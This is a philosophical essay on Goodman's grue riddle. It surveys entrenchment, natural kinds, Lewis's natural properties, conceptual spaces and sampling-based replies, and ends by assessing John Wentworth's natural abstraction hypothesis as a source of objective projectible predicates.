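# Natural abstractions as a source of objective projectible predicates

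## Goodman's riddle and what an answer has to supply

The new riddle of induction asks which ways of classifying things can support conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Nelson Goodman first presented it in 1946, and its best-known statement is in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Goodman's central example is the invented colour word "grue", which fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does but leads to a different prediction about the next one. Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because of how people have used language in the past. Many philosophers find this answer inadequate. One newer hope for a better answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that the world has low-dimensional summaries useful for prediction and that a wide variety of capable learners converge on them.

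Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can show such reasoning to be reliable, and that people do it out of habit. Goodman accepted most of this. In his account, rules of deduction are justified by agreeing with the inferences people accept, and people give up inferences that break a rule they are unwilling to amend. He held that induction can be justified only in the same way, so the remaining task is to state its rules. Those rules must distinguish general claims that gain support from their instances from those that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates this with two inferences of the same grammatical form. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in the room who is a third son does not support the claim that every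 man in the room is one.

### The emerald case

Suppose a gemmologist has examined many emeralds and found every one green. Let T be a future date. A thing is grue if someone examines it before T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Bleen is defined the same way, with the two colours swapped.

| | Someone examines it before T | Nobody examines it before T |
|---|---|---|
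| It is green | grue | bleen |
| It is blue | bleen | grue |

Every emerald in the notebook belongs in the top left cell. So each entry "this emerald is green" can be matched with "this emerald is grue", and for stones examined before T, the two statements are either both true or both false. If instances support generalizations, the notebook supports "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". But the two generalizations conflict about every emerald not examined before T, since the first implies that it is blue and the second that it is green.

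The riddle does not depend on the color blue. Goodman also defined "grund", which applies to green things examined up to a certain time and to round things not examined by then. One can define a word that makes the same observations support nearly any prediction. As Goodman put it, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* compares this to drawing a curve through a finite set of data points, where many curves pass through all the points but differ elsewhere.

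A predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others. To project a predicate is to infer that it is true of unobserved cases because it was true of observed ones. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support that inference. Almost everyone agrees that green is projectible and grue is not, and the riddle is to explain what makes them different.

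A grue thing does not change colour at T, though readers often suppose it does, and Goodman later listed this as a common misunderstanding. A green emerald examined before T is grue, and it stays both green and grue for ever, because the definition depends only on whether someone examined it in time. If all emeralds were grue, the stones still in the ground at T would be blue and always would have been. The odd thing would be that miners had happened to dig up all the green ones first. Some writers do use a version in which colour changes. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) counts a thing as grue at a given moment if it is green then and the moment is before the start of 2020, or if it is blue then and the moment is later, so a green stone would have to turn blue to stay grue. Much the same riddle arises either way, but Goodman's original version is harder to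 dismiss because it does not require any stone to change colour.

### The symmetry between the two vocabularies

Most people first object that grue is a cheat because its definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap made a version of this objection in 1947, proposing that predicates fit for induction are purely qualitative, with no reference to particular times or places. Philosophers call a predicate positional if its definition contains such a reference.

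Goodman answered by imagining people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words and have to have "green" explained to them. They would be told that a thing is green if someone examines it before T and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before T and it is bleen. The definition of "blue" is the same with "grue" and "bleen" swapped. Both definitions are correct, as the table confirms, and for these speakers the definition of "green" mentions a date. Whether "grue" is defined by a date therefore depends on which language one starts from, and no feature of grammar or meaning makes English the right place to start.

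Whether a predicate mentions a date would be a poor test of projectibility even without the symmetry. The *Projectibility* supplement notes that "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" is positional but useful in cosmology. "Is a third son" mentions no date but is useless for generalizing about the men in a room.

Philosophers disagree about how far the symmetry extends. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, observes that all parties accept the interchangeable definitions, but argues that this agreement leaves much open. Ordinary science implies that a green emerald someone has examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, since looking at a stone does not colour it. A believer in grue could insist that it would have been blue, but they would then be disagreeing about how emeralds behave, and general explanatory considerations count against their view.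 Dorst presses a different form of the challenge, in which the grue-speaker accepts all the actual facts but counts different possible situations as most similar to the actual one. Warren replies that anyone who uses "similar" so differently has changed the meaning of "would have been", so the two sides no longer contradict each other. This seems right as far as it goes. It shows that Goodman's symmetry between definitions does not automatically extend to everything one might say about emeralds, so facts about the world could still favour one predicate over the other.

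### Entrenchment

Goodman chose between such hypotheses by entrenchment, which is how often people have projected a predicate in the past, rather than by the structure of the world. He considered general hypotheses of the form "all Fs are Gs" and kept those that are supported (they have positive instances), unviolated (they have no negative ones) and unexhausted (some cases remain unexamined). Both emerald hypotheses pass. When two of the remaining hypotheses conflict, one overrides the other if its predicate is much better entrenched in one position, F or G, and at least as well entrenched in the other. Both hypotheses use "emerald", so only "green" and "grue" need comparing, and people have projected "green" far more often. The green hypothesis is therefore projectible and the grue hypothesis unprojectible. When neither of two conflicting hypotheses overrides the other, Goodman classed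 both as nonprojectible.

A word is entrenched only because the class of things it picks out is entrenched. Projections made with the French word "vert" therefore add to the entrenchment of "green", and a new synonym for "green" would immediately be just as entrenched.

Dorst describes a long exchange in which Andrzej Zabludowski attacked the theory from 1974 onwards and Goodman and Joseph Ullian answered each time. The theory's deeper motive appears in Goodman's 1960 reply to Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein. They had suggested that projectible predicates are those a single picture can represent: green paint alone can represent green, whereas grue needs green paint for the early cases and blue for the later ones. Goodman pointed out that a patch of black and white cross-hatching could represent grue just as well. Anyone who objects that people don't normally represent colours this way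 is appealing to custom, and might as well appeal to the custom of saying "green". The same reply can be tried against any proposed test, including one stated in the language of probability, by looking for a non-standard reading on which grue passes. If only the customary reading excludes grue, the test relies on custom.

The usual complaint is that a history of use is too accidental to support a theory of good inference, and that it describes what people do without explaining why they are right to do it. If earlier generations had said "grue", the same rule would now make "grue" projectible. Goodman (1984) was not persuaded, and held that why some categories became entrenched while others did not "does not matter here", and that entrenchment makes categories right rather than the other way round. Hume's critics had similarly objected that habit explains where predictions come from but not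 whether they are legitimate, and Goodman thought philosophers owed Hume an apology.

Even so, the complaint has force, because people who project green have predicted well and entrenchment doesn't explain why. The record of past predictions can't explain it without a further induction. A word defined like grue but with its date set at 1900 would have led people to expect blue emeralds in 1901. They would have been wrong, which may be why no such word caught on. But grue with a date still in the future has the same record as green, and we would need projectible predicates to infer from the failure of the expired words that it will fail too.

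Dorst raises a second difficulty, which arises within Goodman's own approach. Counting past projections of green assumes that people who said "green" were picking out the green things. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 meant addition by "plus", and not "quus", an operation that gives the same sums for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every past calculation fits both. Similarly, every past use of "green" on an examined stone fits the class of grue things. If this is a real obstacle, facts about entrenchment are no easier to know than facts about which classes are natural, and Goodman loses his main reason for preferring them.

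### Four demands on an answer

Whether entrenchment is a good answer depends largely on what the question is taken to be. Dorst separates identifying the acceptable inductions from justifying them. Warren distinguishes warrant that rests on what the reasoner believes and can access from warrant that can rest on external facts the reasoner may not know. Combined, these distinctions give as many as four things an answer might be asked to supply, and "objective" means something different in each case.

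An answer must at least supply a rule that sorts predicates into projectible and unprojectible, which is mainly what Goodman wanted. The rule has to be informative, since "project the projectible ones" is correct but doesn't help anyone identify them. It is objective if its results don't depend on the language in which it is applied, so that speakers of English and of the grue language both end up with green. "Avoid predicates defined by a date" fails this test because the grue language defines green by a date. Entrenchment gives the same result for one community's history in any vocabulary (leaving aside the worry about "quus"), but a community with a different history would get a different result.

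One can also ask for a fact that makes the rule's sorting of predicates correct. Here "objective" would mean that the fact holds whatever anyone says or believes. Entrenchment is a fairly solid fact, but it is a fact about speakers, unlike a fact about how emeralds come to have their colour.

Nature might also favour green without anybody being able to tell until T has passed, when they can simply look. So we may want a method that learners can apply before T, using the records they have then. On a demanding standard, the method is objective if learners with the same records reach the same verdict whatever vocabulary they began with, and without assuming the verdict at the start. Some theories are less demanding. Warren describes one, due to Samir Okasha, on which people who believe that a stone's colour does not depend on being examined are warranted in projecting green, and those who believe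 that it does are warranted in projecting grue.

Finally, one can ask for a reason to follow the rule. The rule "project whichever predicate has the shorter English name" is precise, depends only on facts about spelling, and can be applied by anyone today. It selects "grue" over "green", but nobody has a reason to follow it, because a predicate's length has no connection with whether predictions come true. An objective reason would persuade even a grue-speaker, assuming only that the grue-speaker wants true predictions. Most philosophers still demand such a reason, though Goodman would have called the demand impossible to meet.

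An argument can meet one of these demands and not another. It might establish that the facts about emeralds favour green but leave unclear whether a learner could find this out before T. Showing that every learner would settle on green would not show that green is correct, because the learners might all share a bias.

### Some ideas from probability

The natural abstraction hypothesis and its supporting theorems use a little probability theory. A random variable is an uncertain quantity, together with a probability for each value it might take. For example, the colour of the next emerald is a random variable, which might have a probability of 0.99 for green and 0.01 for blue.

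Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice without revealing which coin it is. The two tosses are observables, meaning variables whose values the learner's model predicts. The coin's identity is a latent variable, meaning a variable included in the model to explain why the observables are correlated. With emeralds, the colour records of different batches are observables, and a latent variable might be whatever common cause gives stones of that kind their colour.

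Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. The two tosses are not independent. Before any toss the chance of heads is 50%, but after one head it is 82% for the next toss, because the head is evidence that the heads-heavy coin is in play. Tell the learner which coin it is, and the first toss stops being informative about the second. The tosses are then conditionally independent given the coin, which in symbols is

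P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z),

where X and Y are the tosses, Z is the coin, and the upright bar means "given".

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. In the bag example, the second toss has an entropy of 1 bit at first, about 0.68 bits once the learner has seen the first toss, and 0.47 bits if the learner knows which coin it is. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the values, not on their names, so when everyone knows which stones came up before T, a record kept in "grue" and "bleen" has as many bits as one kept in "green" and "blue".

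A learner's predictive distribution is its joint probability distribution over all the observables, including those not yet seen. Someone who projects green and someone who projects grue can assign the same probabilities to every record made before T and opposite ones to the first stone examined afterwards. Learners with different vocabularies can still make the same prediction. A native speaker of the grue language who gives a probability of 0.99 to "bleen" for that stone is making the same prediction as an English speaker who gives 0.99 to "green".

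## Earlier proposals that nature picks the predicates

An obvious reply to Goodman is that two green emeralds are alike in a way that a green one and a blue one are not, even if "grue" applies to both. This likeness existed before anyone had a word for it, so the history of the words seems irrelevant. Several philosophers have built theories on this idea, and they differ mainly over what makes shared greenness count for more than shared grueness.

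### Why similarity needs a weighting

In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, proved that similarity can't be measured by counting the predicates that two things share. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem, because on such a count an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two distinguishable swans are to each other.

The four cells of the emerald table are enough to show why. Suppose every stone is either green or blue, and either examined before T or unexamined, which gives four kinds of stone. Each predicate is either true or false of each kind, so if we treat two words as one predicate when they are true of the same kinds, there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates. We can now compare a green examined stone with two unexamined stones.

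| Predicates it shares with a green unexamined stone | Predicates it shares with a blue unexamined stone |
|---|---|
| green | grue |
| green or examined | blue or examined |
| green or unexamined | green or unexamined |
| green or blue | green or blue |

Each pair shares four predicates. In general, with n kinds of thing there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two kinds share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a predicate true of both can be either true or false of each of the other n − 2.

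Breaking the tie requires giving some predicates more weight. If "green" counts three times and every other predicate once, the two green stones score 6 and the mixed pair still scores 4. If "grue" counts three times instead, the scores swap. Counting only basic features still requires a choice, because which features are basic depends on the language. In English they are colour and whether someone examined the stone, so the two green stones share one feature and the mixed pair shares none. In the grue language, the mixed pair shares "grue" and the two green stones share nothing, because one is grue and examined while the other is bleen and unexamined.

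The theorem doesn't show that similarity is an illusion. It shows that anyone who explains projectibility by similarity owes an account of the weights.

### Quine on inherited standards

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, held that a projectible predicate is one true of all and only the things of some kind, and that a kind is roughly a group of things similar to one another. He took the weights for different respects of similarity from psychology. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green stone and a blue one that are both grue, so green things form a kind and grue things don't. Quine used the same idea to answer Carl Hempel's puzzle, in which a green leaf seems to support "all ravens are black" because it is a non-black thing that is not a raven. Non-black things and non-ravens are not kinds, so the leaf doesn't support any claim about ravens.

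Quine admitted that similarity is scientifically dubious and can't be defined in logical terms, but he thought that learners must start with some standard of similarity. A child who learns "yellow" from a few samples has to see the next yellow thing as more like those samples than a red thing is. If all stimuli seemed equally alike, the child could learn nothing from the samples.

Quine used natural selection to explain where the inborn standard of similarity comes from and why it leads to good predictions. Animals whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die young, and the survivors passed on a sense that fits the world reasonably well.

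This explains a good deal, but it has the same problem as entrenchment. Two lineages of animals could live on green fruit, one born expecting the next fruit to be green and the other born expecting it to be grue, with T a century from now. Until T, both expect the same of every fruit they meet, so they eat the same meals and leave the same number of descendants. Selection works on differences in survival and reproduction, so it can't have favored either expectation before then.

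A defender of Quine could answer that selection works on bodies, and that an animal disposed to project grue would need an internal clock to switch its expectations at T. Such a clock would use energy and has so far brought no benefit, so it would seldom evolve. This is probably the right account of why real animals project green, but it depends on eye pigments and nerve cells working the same way after T, which a believer in grue could also question. Quine expected the objection that he was using induction to defend induction. It did not trouble him, because he regarded philosophy as part of science and thought it free to use scientific results. On that view he can explain the habit of projecting green, but his explanation would not persuade someone who doubts that the habit will keep working.

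Quine described a gradual move from an inborn sense of similarity to standards that scientific theories supply, as when zoologists stopped classing whales with fish. Colour becomes less important in this move. Quine called it "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". According to *Simple Colours* (2009), most philosophers would accept the second half of that remark. The scientific standards are better than the inborn ones, but they too have been kept because they worked in the past, so the same difficulty applies to them.

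### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis proposed that the world itself determines which properties count for more. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, begins by counting any class of actual or possible things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike. This is Watanabe's tie without the restriction to a finite list.

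Lewis's remedy is to single out a small class of natural properties, which make things resemble each other and matter to their causal powers. He was willing to define them through David Armstrong's theory of universals, on which things that resemble each other literally have something in common. Armstrong's universals are few, and Lewis lists grue among the would-be universals excluded by the theory, along with "golden or wooden" and "owned by Fred". But Lewis also allowed that naturalness might be a basic fact that can't be analyzed further. Either way, naturalness comes in degrees. Unit charge is perfectly natural, and being metallic is less so. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Natural Properties* includes green and grue among its opening examples of the contrast between more and less natural properties, next to "electrically charged" and "electrically charged and not part of a fish".

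In the 1983 paper Lewis uses natural properties to explain how thoughts and words get their content. Hilary Putnam had argued that if an interpretation only has to make our total theory true, then countless bizarre interpretations pass. Lewis replied that naturalness makes some properties more eligible than others to be what we are thinking about. On his view, when a person's behaviour fits both "believes emeralds are green" and "believes emeralds are grue", the correct interpretation is the green one. He treats Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" similarly. Addition works the same way when the numbers get large, while quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so a person means addition by default.

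If Lewis is right, this answers Dorst's worry that nothing in past usage makes "green" pick out the green things. It also blocks Goodman's usual reply, because on Lewis's view how natural a property is doesn't depend on custom or on people's interest in it.

That independence makes it harder to use naturalness to answer the riddle. Lewis's argument is about what people believe, and people can clearly believe that the emeralds still in the ground are green and be wrong. Whether naturalness also gives us a reason to expect them to be green is a separate question. And if the ranking does not depend on learners, they need some way to find out what it is.

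### Pruss's objection

On a common reading of Lewis, a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which are the properties of fundamental physics. Alexander Pruss has argued that this ranks properties incorrectly. In *Induction, naturalness and physicalism*, Pruss (2014) tries to define green this way. A first attempt is that a green thing, in light between 484 and 789 terahertz, mainly reflects or transmits the part between 526 and 606. The definition still has to replace terahertz with a unit from physics and say what reflection and transmission are.

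An object is "nesitively charged" if it is negatively charged and the year is before 3000, or positively charged and the year is 3000 or later. Charge is perfectly natural or close to it, and the date can be given as a number of Planck times (a very small unit of time fixed by physical constants) since the Big Bang, so the full definition is probably shorter than any full definition of green. If green is natural enough to project, then "nesitively charged" should be too. But although all electrons observed so far are nesitively charged, nobody should infer that electrons will be nesitively charged in the year 3000.

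Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, gives a second case. A thing is "eblite" if it exists wholly before 2100 and emits no visible light, or exists wholly after 2100 and glows white. Every snowflake anyone has seen is eblite, but it would be unreasonable to expect snowflakes to glow white after 2100.

These examples defeat any theory on which a predicate is projectible when its naturalness exceeds a fixed threshold. Lewis's defenders can reply by comparing only predicates that conflict. Negative charge is more natural than nesitive charge, and giving off no light is more natural than being eblite. Green is more natural than grue, since a definition of grue in physical terms has to contain the definition of green and add a definition of blue and a date. How green compares with "nesitively charged" doesn't matter if the two never conflict over the same case.

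"All leaves are green" and "all leaves are eblite" do compete, though, if a leaf that glows white doesn't count as green. Both fit the leaves seen so far, but they conflict about the leaves of 2101, and "eblite" has the shorter physical definition. A defender of naturalness can still get the right answer by working down from the most natural predicates. "All leaves give off no light" defeats "all leaves are eblite", and a defeated hypothesis can't defeat others, including "all leaves are green". This rule is workable and looks much like Goodman's, with naturalness in place of entrenchment. But it needs the whole ranking of predicates, and Pruss points out that we are far from having discovered the perfectly natural properties.

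Pruss prefers to measure complexity in terms of the properties that are natural for us, meaning the directly observable ones. By that measure, green is much simpler than grue or eblite. But a creature whose senses presented things as grue or bleen would have to project grue. Pruss briefly answers that we should trust what is merely natural for us because human nature sets the standards of human reasoning. In a comment under the post, he accepts that this answer ignores reliability. Reliability matters a lot, though, to anyone who wants to predict the colour of the next emerald.

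### Conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed a geometric criterion for natural properties in 1990. In his theory, a mind represents things as points in a space whose axes are qualities such as hue, brightness or temperature. Points that lie close together represent similar things, and a property is a region of the space. He counted a property as natural only if its region is convex, meaning that every point between any two points in the region is also in the region.

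Grue seems to fail this test. Take a space with hue on one axis and time on the other, and number the hues so that blue runs from 0 to 10 and green from 10 to 20. In the version Gärdenfors used, a thing is grue if it is green before T or blue afterwards. Hue 12 three years before T and hue 2 one year after T are therefore both grue. Halfway between them lies hue 7 one year before T, which is blue too early to be grue, so the grue region is not convex. The green region is convex, because it occupies the band from 10 to 20 at all times and any point between two points of the band is also in the band.

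The result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the hue numbers stay the same before T, but after T each hue h is renumbered as 20 − h. Grue now occupies the band from 10 to 20 at all times, so it is convex. Green occupies that band until T and the band from 0 to 10 afterward, and the same test points show that it is not convex. On the new scale, hue 12 three years before T and hue 2 one year after T are both green, but the point halfway between them, hue 7 one year before T, is blue.

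In *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, Täljedal draws both spaces and shows that the second is as orderly as the first. After T, the new scale is a mirror image of the old one, which preserves the distances between colours and keeps each colour's neighbours on the colour circle the same. Judgements about how alike two colours are at any one time therefore fit both spaces equally well. The spaces differ only in how they compare a colour before T with a colour after it, and the riddle is about that comparison.

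Gärdenfors conceded that it is "not difficult to construct a conceptual space" in which grue is convex, but answered that only spaces built on natural quality dimensions count. Täljedal objects that the axes then rule out grue, not convexity. Gärdenfors can add that psychologists can recover the axes from people's judgements of similarity, and that evolution has presumably fitted them to the world. But nobody tested before T can have seen colours both before and after T, and the appeal to evolution again runs into the difficulty about the two lineages.

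Mormann also objects to the rule, arguing that convexity is ill-defined and unstable for many colour spaces. The colour circle shows part of the problem, since there are two ways round from any point to any other. Täljedal points to good predicates that fail the test. On axes of time and being alive or dead, "mortal" covers being alive early and dead late, which is not a convex region, yet "all men are mortal" is as well supported as a generalization can be. A defender could make "mortal" convex by using an axis for length of life, but this again rescues the rule by choosing the axis.

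Täljedal suggests that grue may be projectible after all, and that confirming it means observing an emerald both before and after the date, much as confirming that a glass is fragile means seeing it whole and then broken. This works only for the version of grue that requires a change of colour. On Goodman's definition, a green stone examined last week is already a full instance of grue.

### Projecting gerrymandered properties

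Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, doubt that a predicate has to be natural to be projectible. They argue that two conditions are enough for a property's frequency in a sample to be close to its frequency in the whole population. The first is that the sampling is random, so that every possible sample of a given size is equally likely. The second is that the choice of sample does not affect the intrinsic properties of things, which are the properties a thing has because of how it and its parts are, regardless of its surroundings.

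They simulated drawing random samples of 100 from a population of 10,000 objects, with a million runs for each frequency of the property in the population. The average gap between the property's frequency in the sample and in the population was largest, at just under 0.04, when half the objects had the property. The property could be any set of objects, provided that membership in the set did not depend on which objects were sampled.

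Next they built a grue-like property, which an object has if it is in the sample and has the original property, or is outside the sample and lacks it. If every object has the original property, then all 100 sampled objects have the grue-like one and none of the other 9,900 do. The grue-like property's frequency is therefore 100% in the sample and 1% in the population, a gap of 0.99.

One could reverse the simulation by fixing the grue-like property first and letting the original property depend on the sample. Thorn and Schurz acknowledge this, but say the reversal is impossible for green and grue because green is intrinsic. If a grue-speaker claims that grue is the intrinsic one, they answer that the disagreement is factual and that common sense and established science support green. They think they may rely on science here because they don't aim to refute a sceptic about induction. This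 is reasonable, but it means that the simulations show what follows if green is the stable property, and give no independent evidence that it is. Random sampling is also a demanding condition, since miners reach the shallow stones first and an emerald buried too deep to mine can't be in anyone's sample.

Intrinsicness does not exclude every troublesome predicate. Suppose each emerald has a unique mass, and consider the predicate "is blue or has one of these masses", where the list gives the mass of every emerald examined so far. The predicate is intrinsic and mentions no date, but projecting it would lead us to expect the unexamined emeralds to be blue. Thorn and Schurz block it with a further rule, which rejects a predicate if we know that the sampled things satisfy it only through another property whose frequency we know to be different outside the sample. The rule is strict. In one of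 their examples, a device assigns a 0 or a 1 to each whole number from 0 to 1,000,000, and a random sample of 1,000 results fits a simple pattern. Their theory does not allow projecting the pattern without background information about what such devices are likely to do.

At the end of the paper, Thorn and Schurz return to natural properties as an aid when data are scarce. They generated populations of a million objects in a space with four quality dimensions, each ranging from 0 to 1. The objects clustered around eight randomly placed prototypes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each dimension. One system of categories divided the space into eight equal slabs along the first dimension. The other, more natural system used a standard clustering method to divide the sampled objects into eight groups of similar things, then assigned every point in the space to the nearest group. Across 100,000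 populations for each of six sample sizes, the natural categories gave more accurate estimates of population frequencies when samples were small, and the advantage faded as samples grew. Thorn and Schurz describe the difference as small but expect it to matter to animals that must generalize from a few cases.

Some of that advantage may come from fitting the categories to the sample. With only eight objects, for example, the clustering method puts one in each group, so no group can be empty or overfull by chance, as a slab can. Repeating the comparison on objects with no clusters would show how much of the advantage comes from this fitting. Neither system contains a grue-like category, so the result is evidence about which ordinary categories to use, but not about whether to use green or grue.

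The clustering method also needs distances between objects, and Thorn and Schurz supply these by starting from "a preferred quality space". A believer in grue could run the same method on different axes and get different clusters. Quine's inborn sense of similarity, Lewis's ranking and Gärdenfors's axes are likewise given before the learner consults any records. None of these philosophers derives the privileged list or space from the records, or shows that learners who began with different ones would come to agree.

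## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the argument built on it

The natural abstraction hypothesis might let us derive the privileged predicates from the world instead of assuming them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), developed it in a series of online posts. He wanted to know whether AI systems would form concepts that people could recognise, since people care about trees and cars rather than the positions of atoms. But the hypothesis applies to any learner that builds a model of its surroundings.

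Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, begins with the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. "Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time or many steps along a chain of causes. The dimension of a description is roughly how many separate numbers it contains. A gear has a vast number of atoms, each with its own position and velocity, but the gear's angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth calls such summaries abstractions, and they are natural if many kinds of learner would use approximately the same ones.

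Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries of this kind. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners find and use these summaries, and human-compatibility is the claim that the summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical, and hopes to prove theorems about convergence.

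Each claim could be true without the others. The world might have good summaries that some capable learners don't use. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth pointed out that a system could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with only noise in between. He expects real learners to avoid this because evolution and machine training favour strategies that still work when the data change a little. A comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that learning algorithms have different inductive biases, or tendencies to prefer some patterns over others that fit the same data. A theorem about convergence might therefore have to assume something about the algorithm.

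Learners can also agree because they copied one another. Most people divide the hour into sixty minutes for this reason, and no physical process requires it. Human concepts could also miss summaries that every other capable learner finds. Wentworth accepts that this sometimes happens, though he doesn't think the old habit of calling whales fish is an example, since whales share many properties with fish and sit at the edge of both groups. If human-compatibility failed for colour words, we would have to conclude that "green" had always been the wrong word to project.

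### The gas example

The clearest case is a gas, which Wentworth models as billiard balls bouncing without friction in a sealed box. A learner measures the balls now and wants to predict their state much later.

Consider a row of balls of radius R, spaced a distance L apart. Someone strikes the first ball at an angle that is wrong by a tiny amount Δθ. When it reaches the second ball, it is off line by about LΔθ, so it hits off-centre and sends the second ball away with an angular error of about (L/2R)Δθ. Each collision multiplies the error by the same factor, so after n collisions it is roughly

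(L/2R)ⁿ × Δθ.

If the balls have a radius of 3 centimetres and stand 60 centimetres apart, an error in the direction grows tenfold with each collision. An error of a billionth of a radian grows to about one radian, or 57 degrees, by the ninth collision, and the original measurement no longer helps predict the direction. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball the uncertainty grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks on the table after 12 bounces.

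The motion is deterministic and reversible, so the collisions preserve information, but they make the later state depend on finer and finer details of the earlier one. On AXRP, Wentworth illustrated this with a system whose state is a single number written in binary. The first 10 digits after one step depend on the first 11 digits at the start, those after two steps depend on the first 12, and so on. A learner who can measure the first 30 digits can therefore predict the first 10 for 20 steps, and fewer after that.

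Collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so if the learner knows the total to within 1% now, it will still know it to within 1% after a million collisions. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay the same. These three quantities carry nearly all the usable information about the state of the box much later. The learner's best prediction is the most spread-out probability distribution that fits them, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution.

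According to *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, a later post, even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist, because its measurements would also have limited precision. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher who later reviewed Wentworth's work, described the situation as a plateau. A learner's predictions improve as it works out the physics, but once it reaches the Boltzmann distribution they stop improving unless it can simulate every particle exactly. (Whether this holds for a learner that cares about only one particle is a matter of dispute.)

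Details can also become useless for prediction without chaotic motion. The same post describes a function with a million binary inputs and a yes-or-no output, chosen by coin toss for each combination of inputs. Suppose a learner knows the whole function and all but 50 of the inputs. Almost exactly half of the 2⁵⁰ remaining combinations give "yes", so the 999,950 known inputs typically provide less than 10⁻¹⁵ of a bit of information about the output. Nearly all functions with many inputs are like this. Quantities that a learner can predict from incomplete measurements are therefore unusual, which gives some reason to expect that learners looking for them will find the same ones.

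### Starting from the territory

Writers in this field often call the world "the territory" and a learner's model of it "the map". A commenter on *Natural Latents*, another post on natural abstractions, calls the physics of heat "territory first". Physicists began by noticing that heat moves things and eventually arrived at entropy and large-scale states. The commenter contrasts this with starting from the conviction that dogs are things and working backwards, and worries that the dog example is circular. A similar worry applies to emeralds, since anyone who asks what emeralds have in common has already decided which stones to compare.

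Wentworth thinks of his project in much the same way, though he has not used the phrase "territory first" for the gas argument. When a reader suggested that natural abstractions might be a property of the universe and not of the learning algorithm, he replied that this was possibly the best short summary of his hypotheses he had seen. *Convergence of abstractions* uses "objective" in a related sense, to describe abstractions that the environment determines.

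This improves on the proposals of Quine, Lewis and Gärdenfors, which took their privileged standards as given, because the way the balls move gives energy its special role in the gas. The argument does assume that learners can't measure the initial state perfectly. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, asked why anyone would be uncertain if physics is deterministic. Wentworth answered that many different states of the table look the same to a person with a ruler, and that a person has too few atoms to record the state of everything else. This limit applies to any learner that is a small part of the world it studies, so the assumption weakens the claim of objectivity only slightly.

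The argument also assumes that the laws of motion will still hold after T. Knowing the energy today helps to predict the gas after T only if collisions then work as they do now, and someone who doubts that unexamined emeralds are green could doubt this too. The gas example therefore shows how the facts could favour some summaries over others, but not how a learner could establish before T that they do.

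### Why a discrete set would matter

Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that distinct natural abstractions are not arbitrarily close to each other. For example, a gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature τ. One could define infinitely many mixed quantities ωᵃτᵇ, which vary continuously with the exponents a and b. If the discreteness claim is right, learners will track the speed, the temperature or both, and ignore the mixtures.

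His main evidence is that people can learn words at all. A baby learns "apple" from one or two examples. A one-megabyte image has eight million bits, so there are 2 to the power of eight million possible images, and "apple" could in principle mean any set of them. Nobody could find the right set by checking examples one at a time, so the baby must already have a short list of candidates. This argument is persuasive that the list exists, but less so about where it comes from. Quine's inborn sense of similarity would explain fast learning equally well, and children born with grue and bleen on their list would learn those words just as fast.

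Discreteness matters for the riddle because there is a different grue for every date T. Among the stones that someone will eventually examine, green and grue differ only on those first examined after T, so the later T is, the fewer stones they differ on. If green is a natural abstraction and natural abstractions are discrete, then any grue with a late enough date is too close to green to be a natural abstraction as well, which would exclude infinitely many rivals.

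But if one of those late-dated grues were natural, discreteness would equally exclude green. So discreteness shows only that at most one of the two is natural, and we need some other reason to think green is the natural one. Discreteness also doesn't exclude a grue dated next Tuesday, which differs from green on most of the stones still to be examined.

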